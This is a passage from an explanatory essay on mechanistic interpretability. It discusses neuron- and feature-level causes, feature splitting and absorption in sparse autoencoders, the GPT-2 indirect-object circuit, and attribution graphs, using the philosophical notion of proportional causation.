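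The plural detectors that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1b are candidates too. The circuit they belong to also works on sentences other than those used to find it. On 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia, patching the eighteen neurons and the head produced 82% of the full shift in verb preference, about the same as on the original sentences. However, the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb.

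Arora and colleagues examined the neurons in an agreement circuit in Llama. One in layer 17 has positive activations for plural nouns in several languages. Another, in layer 19, has negative activations for plural subjects in English and positive activations for what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. This second neuron responds to two things, each with a different range of values, so a range can be a good candidate for a cause even when the neuron as a whole has more than one meaning.

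Labels for neurons need checking, however. An automatic system had described the negative activations of the layer 19 neuron as "direct references to objects or concepts", with no mention of number.

Arora and colleagues found the clearest case of a single influential neuron in a different task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic researchers had earlier studied such questions using learned features in an attribution graph (a map of the influences behind one output). Arora and colleagues took the neuron in layer 23 that contributed most among those associated with naming a capital, and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2. On most of the questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas".

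This result makes the neuron a cause, and an unusually specific one, since the model still got from the city to the state. To call it the proportional cause, we would also want to know whether keeping the neuron in its ordinary range still leads to a capital when other activations change, but the experiment varied only the neuron.

### When a neuron is the proportional cause

A neuron is the proportional cause of an effect if some range of its activation determines whether the effect occurs, whatever the other neurons are doing, and no wider range would. A researcher could test this by holding the neuron's activation within that range, patching in activations from other texts for the rest of its layer, and checking whether the effect persists. Moving the neuron's activation outside the range while keeping everything else the same should then stop the effect.

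Probably no single neuron in Pythia-1b is a proportional cause of subject-verb agreement. If one of the ten neurons at "keys" contributed less and another contributed more, their total along the number direction could stay the same, in which case we would expect the same verb. The total is therefore a better candidate than any one of the ten activations. It is also better than the full list of ten, which distinguishes cases that have the same result.

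The answer also depends on which texts the explanation has to cover. Imagine a neuron that responds to plural subjects and to HTTP requests. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet", HTTP requests never appear, so a high activation may always determine that the verb is plural. Across all the text that the model processes, a high activation could reflect either input, so it doesn't determine the verb form. We can therefore correctly cite the neuron when explaining one of the predictions about these sentences, but we can't say that it represents plurality. Experiments on sentence templates can't distinguish this kind of neuron from a true plural detector. Agreement may also be an unusually favourable case, because grammatical number comes up constantly and rare features are the most likely to share neurons.

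A neuron's activation is always a proportional cause of one effect, the amount of the neuron's fixed vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. The exact activation is enough to explain that amount, and all of its detail is needed. The model's choice of verb comes several steps later, after the contributions of many neurons have been added together.

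## Broad and narrow features from dictionaries of different sizes

If the proportional cause of an output is usually a direction in the network's activations rather than a single neuron, we still have to decide which direction. A model may have one for San Francisco, one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for tourist attractions in general. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find such directions, but whoever trains one has to choose the number of latents in its dictionary, and larger dictionaries tend to have more specific latents. Anthropic calls this number a "knob" that changes the resolution at which we see the model.

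### Why larger dictionaries have narrower latents

If $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$ (zero or positive), $d_i$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant vector, an SAE's approximation of the network's activation vector $x$ is

$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$

Training adjusts the SAE to make a loss as small as possible on average. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this one:

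$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of each direction because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses punctuation to illustrate the effect of the penalty. Suppose the network represents a comma as the sum of a punctuation direction and a comma direction, both of length 1 and at right angles. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction needs both to reconstruct a comma and incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent that points along the sum reconstructs the comma equally well with a penalty of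 $1.41\lambda$. A small dictionary has no room for a separate latent for every punctuation mark, so it does better with one general latent that roughly fits them all. A larger dictionary can have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The general latent may then disappear, leaving the punctuation direction only as a component of the narrower latents.

A proportional description is fitted to the effect being explained. SAE training instead fits features to the activations and to how often things occur, and its loss doesn't depend on what the network does with those activations afterwards. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that a concept has about an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency in the training data is slightly below one divided by the number of latents that are ever active. For that chance, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would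 need a dictionary with roughly a billion such latents. A single dictionary can therefore be fine-grained about common subjects and coarse about rare ones, whatever effect we want to explain.

### Feature splitting

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of different sizes on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. They used the term "feature splitting" for the replacement of one latent by several narrower ones. One family of latents responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data mostly as letters and digits. Templeton and colleagues later saw feature splitting among latents for San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model.

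| Model | Latents in the dictionary | Latents in the family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-layer transformer | 512 | 1 for base64 |
| One-layer transformer | 4,096 | 3 for base64 |
| One-layer transformer | 16,384 | Many more for base64 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | 1 for San Francisco |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | 2 for San Francisco |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | 11 for San Francisco |

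(The sizes for Claude overstate the differences. About 2% of the latents in the smallest of its dictionaries were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, but in the largest it was about 65%.)

The single base64 latent seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. Of the three that replace it, one responds more to letters and another more to digits. These two promote largely the same next tokens, except that the digit latent promotes digits much less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which puts adjacent digits into one token, so the next token can't begin with a digit. The third latent puzzled them until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

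Whether the extra detail matters depends on the effect being explained. The difference between letters and digits hardly matters if the effect is that the next token looks like base64, but it does matter if the effect is that the next token is a digit.

### Three tests for a hierarchy

Yablo's test applies directly to a family of latents only if the narrow ones are related to the broad one as scarlet is to red. That relation has to pass three tests:

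- Inclusion: every case of the narrow property is a case of the broad one. Everything scarlet is red.
- Coverage: every case of the broad property has some narrow form. Nothing is red without being some particular shade of red.
- Exclusion: the narrow forms at any one level exclude each other. Nothing is scarlet and crimson all over.

The answers to these questions may differ depending on whether we ask about the properties the latents seem to represent or about when the latents are active.

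Some families of narrow latents divide a broad feature cleanly. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two latents in Google's Gemma 2 2B that together cover words starting with L, one for words with a capital L and one for words with a lower-case l, with no overlap between the two groups of words. Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of splitting harmless because both latents are easy to identify.

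The base64 family roughly passes inclusion and coverage, because the three narrow latents together seem active wherever the broad one is. The properties they represent fail exclusion, because a token can consist of letters and also belong to a string that encodes ordinary text.

The San Francisco family has a similar problem. A sentence can be about both Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge, and the latent for the bridge is sometimes weakly active for other landmarks in the city. Even if two latents are never active together, that is weak evidence about the network, because the sparsity penalty discourages the SAE from using two latents where one would do.

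Dictionaries often lack latents for rare subjects. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. A text about one of the other boroughs is still about London, but the dictionary has no latent for the borough itself. A combination of latents may still carry that information. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

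### Absorption: when the broad latent is missing

Inclusion can fail, although it seems the safest of the three tests. A latent for words starting with S should be active on "short". Chanin and colleagues found a latent in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short". A latent that responds to variants of "short" is active instead.

They call this feature absorption, because the narrow latent has taken over part of the broad one's role. The narrow latent's direction points only slightly along the S direction, about a fifth as much as the broad latent's does. But it is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes about as much of the S direction. Ablating it affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. When the researchers removed the S component from the latent and repeated the ablation,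 the effect disappeared.

The loss explains why training produces this. Let $s$ be the direction for starting with S and $w$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The network's activation for "short" is $s + w$, and for other S words it is $s$ plus components we can ignore. Suppose the broad latent has the direction $s$ and the narrow one has $w + \delta s$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). If the broad latent's activation on "short" is $1 - \delta$ and the narrow one's is 1, the reconstruction is perfect for any $\delta$:

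$(1-\delta)\,s + (w + \delta s) = s + w$

The penalty does depend on $\delta$. Chanin and colleagues take it to be the sum of the activations, which is $2 - \delta$ for "short" and 1 for any other S word. If "short" makes up a share $p$ of the data and the other S words a share $q$, the average penalty from these two latents is

$p(2 - \delta) + q$

It is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the broad latent is inactive on "short". With $p = 5\%$ and $q = 20\%$, absorption reduces it from 0.30 to 0.25.

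This version of the penalty leaves out the lengths of the directions, and the narrow latent's direction gets longer as $\delta$ rises. The loss that Templeton and colleagues used includes those lengths, so the penalty for "short" is proportional to $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. Absorption still lowers the penalty, but by less than when the lengths are left out.

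Absorption occurs even when an SAE has enough latents to represent every feature. Chanin and colleagues also trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one of them occurred only together with another. Absorption can also be partial. In a variant where the strength of the broad feature varied, the broad latent's activation dropped from 1 to 0.22 when the narrow feature was present too, and to 0 if the broad feature was also somewhat weaker than usual.

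Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer latents active at a time. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where the broad latent is weakly active or several narrow ones share its role.

The inclusion failure is in the latents and not in the properties, since "short" still starts with S. But it means that we can't treat the broad latent as if it were the broad property. The model can give S as the first letter without that latent being active, so its activity isn't necessary for the answer. The total amount of the S direction, whichever latents supply it, is a better candidate for the proportional cause. In line with this, a classifier that the researchers trained to read the first letter directly from the activations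 did better than the matching SAE latents. (It had the advantage of knowing what to look for.)

The usual evidence for a latent's label would not reveal absorption, in which a latent is inactive on some text that fits its label. Templeton and colleagues checked whether the text fits the label when a latent is active, and for strong activations it nearly always did. They found it much harder to measure whether the latent is active whenever the text fits.

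### Narrower latents that combine several properties

Feature splitting suggests that a larger dictionary covers the same content as a smaller one, but with narrower features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. They used SAEs for GPT-2 with 768 to 98,304 latents and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

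If adding a latent improved the reconstruction, it supplied information the smaller SAE lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the stitched SAE was representing the same thing twice, and the new latent had to replace similar ones already there. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted the latents by how closely each one's direction matched any direction in the smaller SAE.

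According to Bussmann and colleagues, when a dictionary doubles in size, about a third of the latents are new and the rest represent similar concepts more sparsely. The new latents aren't narrower forms of anything in the smaller dictionary. For instance, Claude's two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco ones, while the smallest has no counterpart in that area.

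More surprisingly, some of the replacement latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues explain this with a hypothetical network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and it needs two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and needs only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined latents, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

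The three tests can rule out determination but can't establish it. Blue square, blue circle and blue triangle pass all three as forms of blue. Each is blue, every blue shape in the example is one of them, and nothing is two of them at once. But a blue square isn't related to blue as scarlet is to red. Scarlet and crimson differ in colour, whereas a blue square and a blue circle differ only in shape. Red things can be square too, so "blue square" is a conjunction of two independent properties.

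To see whether real latents are conjunctions, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's latents. It broke down a latent for Einstein into components for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Many of the components resembled latents from smaller SAEs. Chanin and colleagues mention an earlier version of the result in which one component was "starts with E", which suggests that the Einstein latent had also absorbed a first-letter feature.

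This is good evidence that many narrow latents are compounds, but it doesn't prove that they are all conjunctions. A latent for commas that had absorbed the punctuation direction would also break down into two parts. The Einstein latent looks like a conjunction of "scientist" and "famous" because a person can be either one without the other. Its Germany component fits neither pattern, because a mention of Einstein isn't a kind of mention of Germany. The meta-SAE also works only with the geometry of the directions, so it can't show whether the network uses the components separately.

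Bricken and colleagues had already seen that splitting does not always produce a tree. In their mathematics and physics latents, features at one level sometimes both split and merged to form the features at the next. We would expect this from conjunctions, since a "blue square" feature has one parent among the colours and another among the shapes.

For causal claims, Woodward's advice to separate factors that we can manipulate independently is a better guide than Yablo's test. If a researcher replaces the activation of a "blue square" latent with that of a "red circle" latent and the output changes, the researcher can't tell whether colour or shape was responsible. With separate variables for colour and shape, the researcher could change one at a time and find out.

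### Training several grains at once

Researchers can train several SAEs and compare them, but this is expensive and leaves each dictionary with its own gaps. Bussmann and colleagues instead put small dictionaries inside larger ones, and named the result a Matryoshka SAE after the Russian nesting dolls. The first few hundred latents, say, must reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own, the first few thousand must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

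$\sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$

where the sum runs over the chosen sizes. (The SAE also has to keep the number of active latents low.)

The "short" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the latent for words starting with S but not the one for "short". With absorption $\delta$, it reconstructs $s + w$ as only $(1-\delta)s$, so the squared error is $1 + \delta^2$. Full absorption would double this error from 1 to 2. Some absorption may remain if the SAE also has the plain sparsity penalty from Chanin and colleagues' proof. Absorption then lowers the penalty by $\lambda\delta$ and raises the squared error by $\delta^2$, so for small $\lambda$ the total loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$.

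In tests on artificial data with a known tree of features, an ordinary SAE's broad latents went inactive when narrower ones were active, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features almost exactly. Bussmann and colleagues then studied a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the corresponding latent for female words was no longer active on it.

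The SAEs compared on Gemma 2 2B had an average of 40 latents active per token. The Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and fewer overlapping directions than ordinary ones, but reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately. They also worked better for detecting a concept from a few latents and for removing a chosen concept, and they mostly kept this performance as the dictionary grew.

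Nesting keeps the early latents of a Matryoshka SAE general, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nothing guarantees the same useful latents will reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead finds hierarchical features with matching pursuit, which picks one latent at a time and fits each new one to whatever the earlier ones left unexplained.

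The nested sizes are also a choice. Bussmann and colleagues either fix them in advance or draw them at random during training, so a Matryoshka SAE has several grains but doesn't show which one suits a particular output.

### A city, a district and two outputs

Suppose a text mentions one of eight equally common districts, four in Los Angeles and four in San Francisco. In San Francisco, the Presidio is next to the Golden Gate Bridge, while South Beach, Rincon Hill and Mission Bay are closer to the Bay Bridge. An imaginary model then completes one sentence about the local baseball team and another about the nearest big bridge. It completes the first with "Giants" for all the San Francisco districts and "Dodgers" for the others, and it completes the second with "Golden Gate" only for the Presidio.

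Assume for now that one latent is active exactly when the district is in San Francisco, and another exactly when it is the Presidio. If the text mentions the Presidio, both are active. The city latent is proportional to "Giants", because any other district of San Francisco would have led to the same answer and a district of Los Angeles would not. It isn't enough for "Golden Gate", since South Beach would have led to "Bay". For that answer, the Presidio latent is the proportional one. Gebharter and Eronen's joint-entropy measure agrees:

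| Latent | "Giants" or not | "Golden Gate" or not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | 1 | 0.10 |
| Presidio | 0.10 | 1 |

A researcher could check this by replacing the Presidio latent's activation with that of a South Beach latent, which should change the bridge the model names but not the team.

Absorption complicates the experiment. If the Presidio latent has absorbed the city direction, the San Francisco latent is inactive, and setting the Presidio latent to zero removes the city as well as the district. The model may then stop answering "Giants", and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the team depends on the district. Replacing the Presidio latent with the South Beach latent avoids this mistake if the South Beach latent has also absorbed the city direction, because the replacement then changes the district but keeps the city.

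Claude 3 Sonnet provides a real case of a broad latent that suits a broad effect. One latent in its smallest dictionary responds to many kinds of error in computer code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not to misspellings in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues set it to three times its maximum on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the result that the code would have produced without the fault. The latent is thus a plausible cause of there being an error message at all. Which message appears probably depends on something narrower, and the researchers suspect that there are many latents for different kinds of error. (They used values far outside the normal range, so the experiment doesn't show that the latent's ordinary values settle the matter.)

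### Whether any size is privileged

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. If they are right, larger dictionaries come closer to the units the network uses. Even so, the largest dictionary wouldn't be best for every explanation, because its latents for districts would be too specific to explain "Giants".

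Leask and colleagues doubt that larger SAEs converge on a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. New latents keep appearing as dictionaries grow, so the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. Many latents in the larger dictionaries also break down into parts. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist, call the choice of dictionary size subjective, and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

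Once someone has stated which output to explain, calling the choice "subjective" is too strong. Whether the network still outputs "Giants" when the district changes is a fact about the network, and it favours the city latent over the district latent whatever the researcher prefers. That is a reason to choose one latent over another, but it doesn't make any one dictionary size the right one. The same dictionary can be too fine for one output and too coarse for another, and the best variable may be a direction that no single latent in any of the dictionaries matches.

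## Heads and layers versus learned features in circuits

To explain an output, researchers have to draw a circuit that shows how one part of the network affects the next. The parts can be components that the model's designers specified, mainly attention heads, or features that a separate model has learned from the activations.

### A circuit made of heads

The best-known circuit of heads comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and its logit was higher by 3.56 on average. (The success rate depends on the prompts and the scoring.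 *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of sparse features in the same model, reports an accuracy of 79.7% on this task.)

A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that the heads carry out this procedure.

The researchers found the heads by path patching. In ordinary activation patching, everything after the changed part recomputes, so the effect may reach the output through many other heads. Path patching changes only the part of a head's effect that reaches a chosen destination without passing through other heads. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names. The researchers started with the heads that directly affect the logits, then worked backwards, repeatedly looking for the heads that affect those already found.

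The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. (The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.)

| Class of head | Where it acts | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token | Word after the first "John" | Copies information about "John" to that word |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals where it is |
| Induction | Second "John" | Attends to the word after the first "John" and sends a similar signal |
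| S-inhibition | Last word | Uses the signal to turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Last word | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | Last word | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Last word | Helps to supply the name if the name movers are missing |

Evidence other than patching also supports these roles. For example, the researchers calculated what each of the three name movers would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

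They tested the whole circuit by mean-ablating the heads outside it. The logit difference dropped by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original. They didn't ablate any neurons in this test, although the model can't do the task without the neurons after the first layer. The heads are therefore sufficient only if we treat the neurons as background.

Backups make this result harder to interpret. When the researchers ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A circuit could leave out the backups and still be faithful, but it would then give the wrong answer about what happens when a name mover fails. Wang and colleagues therefore added a requirement they call completeness. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the whole model, then

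$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$

should be small for every set $K$ of parts in the circuit. In other words, removing the same parts from the circuit and from the model should have about the same effect. It did for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit leaves out something that matters. A simpler circuit, with no backups or negative name movers, had comparable faithfulness and equally large gaps in that search.

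The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model detects the name that occurs twice, repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence should cause errors. The model preferred "John" 23% of the time when the extra sentence repeated "Mary", compared with 0.4% when it repeated "John".

### Heads with several roles

The fact that a name mover head was active is too general to be a proportional cause of the output "Mary". A head's attention weights always add up to one, so the head is always attending to something, and it would have been just as active if the answer had been "John". The head's full output is too specific, because it is a vector of 64 numbers and many different vectors would have led to the same name.

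Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same position. This had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the signal about the position instead, the figure was at least 88%. So once the position of the first "John" is fixed, the name itself hardly matters to what these heads contribute. This is close to Woodward's conditional irrelevance, and it favours the position as the variable over both the head and its exact output.

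Heads can also do different things in different texts. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" comes up again, the heads make "B" more likely. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, their output instead acts as a pointer to the first "John". So we can know that an induction head contributed to a prediction without knowing which of these it was doing.

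A head may have a stable role within one set of sentences, and a short label for it is then harmless. But Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that their labels for heads apply only to the prompt under study. They don't expect a head to have only that role in other texts.

### Attribution graphs

These multiple roles are one reason Anthropic draws circuits with smaller units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced its attribution graphs, each of which covers a single output. Researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method, according to the interpretability research website Neuronpedia.

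The first step is to train a replacement for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same activations it receives. A transcoder instead takes the input to a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the neuron outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{k}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $k$, the predicted output of the neurons in layer $\ell$ is

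$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$

where each $W^{k \to \ell}$ is a matrix learned in training. As with a sparse autoencoder, a penalty keeps most features inactive. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features.

Replacing all the neurons in this way in a smaller 18-layer model changed the most likely next token on half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add back the difference between the true and predicted outputs at every layer and position. They also fix the attention weights, and the factors that rescale each vector, at the values they had in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the result matches the original model exactly on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two arrive at the output in the same way.

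The graph has a node for each active feature, each input token, each correction (an error node) and each likely output. An edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the strength

$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly $s$ feeds into $t$ on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if the total is above a threshold.

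Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. They can typically remove about nine in ten nodes while losing a fifth of the explained behaviour. On one prompt, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. This score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features the graph still includes, and it differs from Wang and colleagues' completeness. There is no natural stopping point in these scores, so the pruning threshold is also a choice about grain.

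Error nodes affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so the explanation stops wherever it reaches one. In one example, Claude refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to an unfinished sentence about which city is the capital of Dallas's state. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes it with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer from similar sentences, or it might first identify the state as Texas.

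In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" promote a group that the researchers call "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups both promote "say Austin". The researchers conclude that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, although it also uses a shortcut.

Because the graph describes the replacement, they then tested the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value:

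- Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected the Texas features.
- Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

In the most informative experiment, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. Then, on the original Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

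This is good evidence that the answer depends on the state. For Texas to be the proportional cause, it must also make no difference which Texas city is used. One could test this by keeping the Texas features fixed and replacing the Dallas features with those for Houston. If the shortcut runs directly from Dallas to Austin, the city may still matter a little, and Texas alone would not fully account for the answer.

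The tests have weaknesses. They use negative feature values, which don't occur in normal use, and Ameisen and colleagues usually chose the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues did, however, choose and label the groups before measuring the effects. They say their graphs give satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, so the Dallas case is one of the successes.

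### Merging features by hand

"Texas" in this explanation is a group of features, which Ameisen and colleagues call a supernode and form by hand. To explain why they group features, they use the made-up name "The National Digital Analytics Group", which the model abbreviates correctly. Three features are active on the word "Digital", each for different contexts or capitalisation. Only the word's initial D matters for the abbreviation, and all three features promote the same later nodes.

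Merging the three features is proportionate because the differences between them don't affect the output. Whether a merger is proportionate also depends on which output is being explained. If the model had to copy the word with its original capitalisation, the same merger could hide the cause.

Single features are often too narrow for the explanations researchers want. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. This is another case of feature splitting. Many features promote the word, each in only some contexts, and larger transcoders tend to make the features narrower still. To explain in general why the model outputs "during", we have to group features.

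But the researchers sometimes group features by the texts that activate them or by their connections in the graph, rather than by their effects, depending on the claim they want to make. The "Michael Jordan" group in another graph includes features for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. None of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

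This doesn't make the groups arbitrary, because a researcher could test one by replacing an active member with another, at a strength that should have the same effect, and checking whether the output stays the same. If the output changes, the group is too coarse for that output. Inhibiting the whole group at once can't show this, only that something in the group matters.

### What fixed attention leaves out

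A graph with fixed attention weights shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it, even though the reason can be the most important part. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list but omits the step that identified 1945 as the right year.

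In Woodward's terms, the fixed attention weights are part of the background. The graph can show what would happen if the attended word carried different information, but not what would make the model attend elsewhere.

Kamath and colleagues supplied much of the missing part a few months later. A head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to. Both vectors come from the residual stream, which a sparse autoencoder can rewrite as a sum of features. The head's attention score, before the step that turns scores into weights, is therefore a sum over pairs of features:

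$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i \, b_j \; u_i^{T} W u_j \; + \; \text{bias and error terms}$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the current position, $b_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the other position, $u_i$ and $u_j$ are their directions, and $W$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

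In the "Aunt Sally" case, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" from these heads' calculations, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice case, the heads attend to an option if a "correct answer" feature is active on it.

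The method explains the score a head gives each position, but because positions compete for attention, researchers still have to look by hand for whatever kept the head from attending elsewhere. The effect is also spread over many heads. To change the answer about Aunt Sally, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, probably because others compensated. When they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many.

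### A part and what it carries

In Kamath and colleagues' graphs, features describe the information and heads describe how it gets from one word to another. This suggests that it is often a mistake to ask which of the two is more proportional.

Proportionality applies only to what Franklin-Hall calls coarse-fine comparisons, between more and less detailed versions of the same variable. A head is a component with fixed parameters. The feature "Texas" is not a less detailed version of a head, just as a message is not a less detailed version of a telephone line, so proportionality does not apply to the choice between them.

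Williams and colleagues describe a related confusion in the word "feature", which can refer to something inside the model or to a property of the input. Philosophers call the first a vehicle and the second its content. The vehicle is the direction or pattern of activity that carries the information, and the content is what that information is about, such as Texas. Only vehicles interact inside the network, but their content explains why those interactions produce sensible answers.

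We can apply proportionality once we replace the head with a variable. The output of head 7 in Pythia-1b is a vector, and its value along the number direction is a coarser description of that vector. The earlier patching results support using the coarser description. If several heads contribute to one feature, their combined outputs are the detailed variable and the feature is the coarse one. But head 7 has no such relation to a feature that another part of the model computes.

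So a circuit with fewer nodes isn't necessarily coarser. Wang and colleagues call circuits of model components "more coarse-grained" than circuits of features. In one sense they are, since 26 heads are far fewer than the hundreds of nodes in a typical pruned attribution graph. But each head outputs a vector, while a feature's activation is one number. A circuit of heads can therefore have few parts and still include far too much detail about what each part does.

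The choice also depends on what we want to explain. If we ask why the model said "Mary" rather than "John", the best answer cites information about which name occurred twice and where. But to explain why the model still says "Mary" after a researcher has ablated the name movers, we have to mention the backup heads.

### Dividing the parameters

Both kinds of circuit divide up what happens while the model runs. Parameter decomposition divides the parameters themselves, by writing them as a sum:

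$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n$

The aim is to find simple components such that the model needs only a few of them for any one text. A component does not have to match a head or a layer. A head with several roles could in principle contribute to several components, and one component could include parts of several heads.

This could give a better division of the machinery, but it changes the causal question. The parameters are the same for every text, so a component alone can't explain why the model outputs "Mary" in one sentence and "John" in another. We also need to describe the input or the activations. A component can explain why the model has the ability at all, and the corresponding intervention is to remove it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists a related method, weight-sparse training, among ways to build models that are easier to interpret from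 the start. It pushes most of a model's parameters to zero, so that each part has few connections.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

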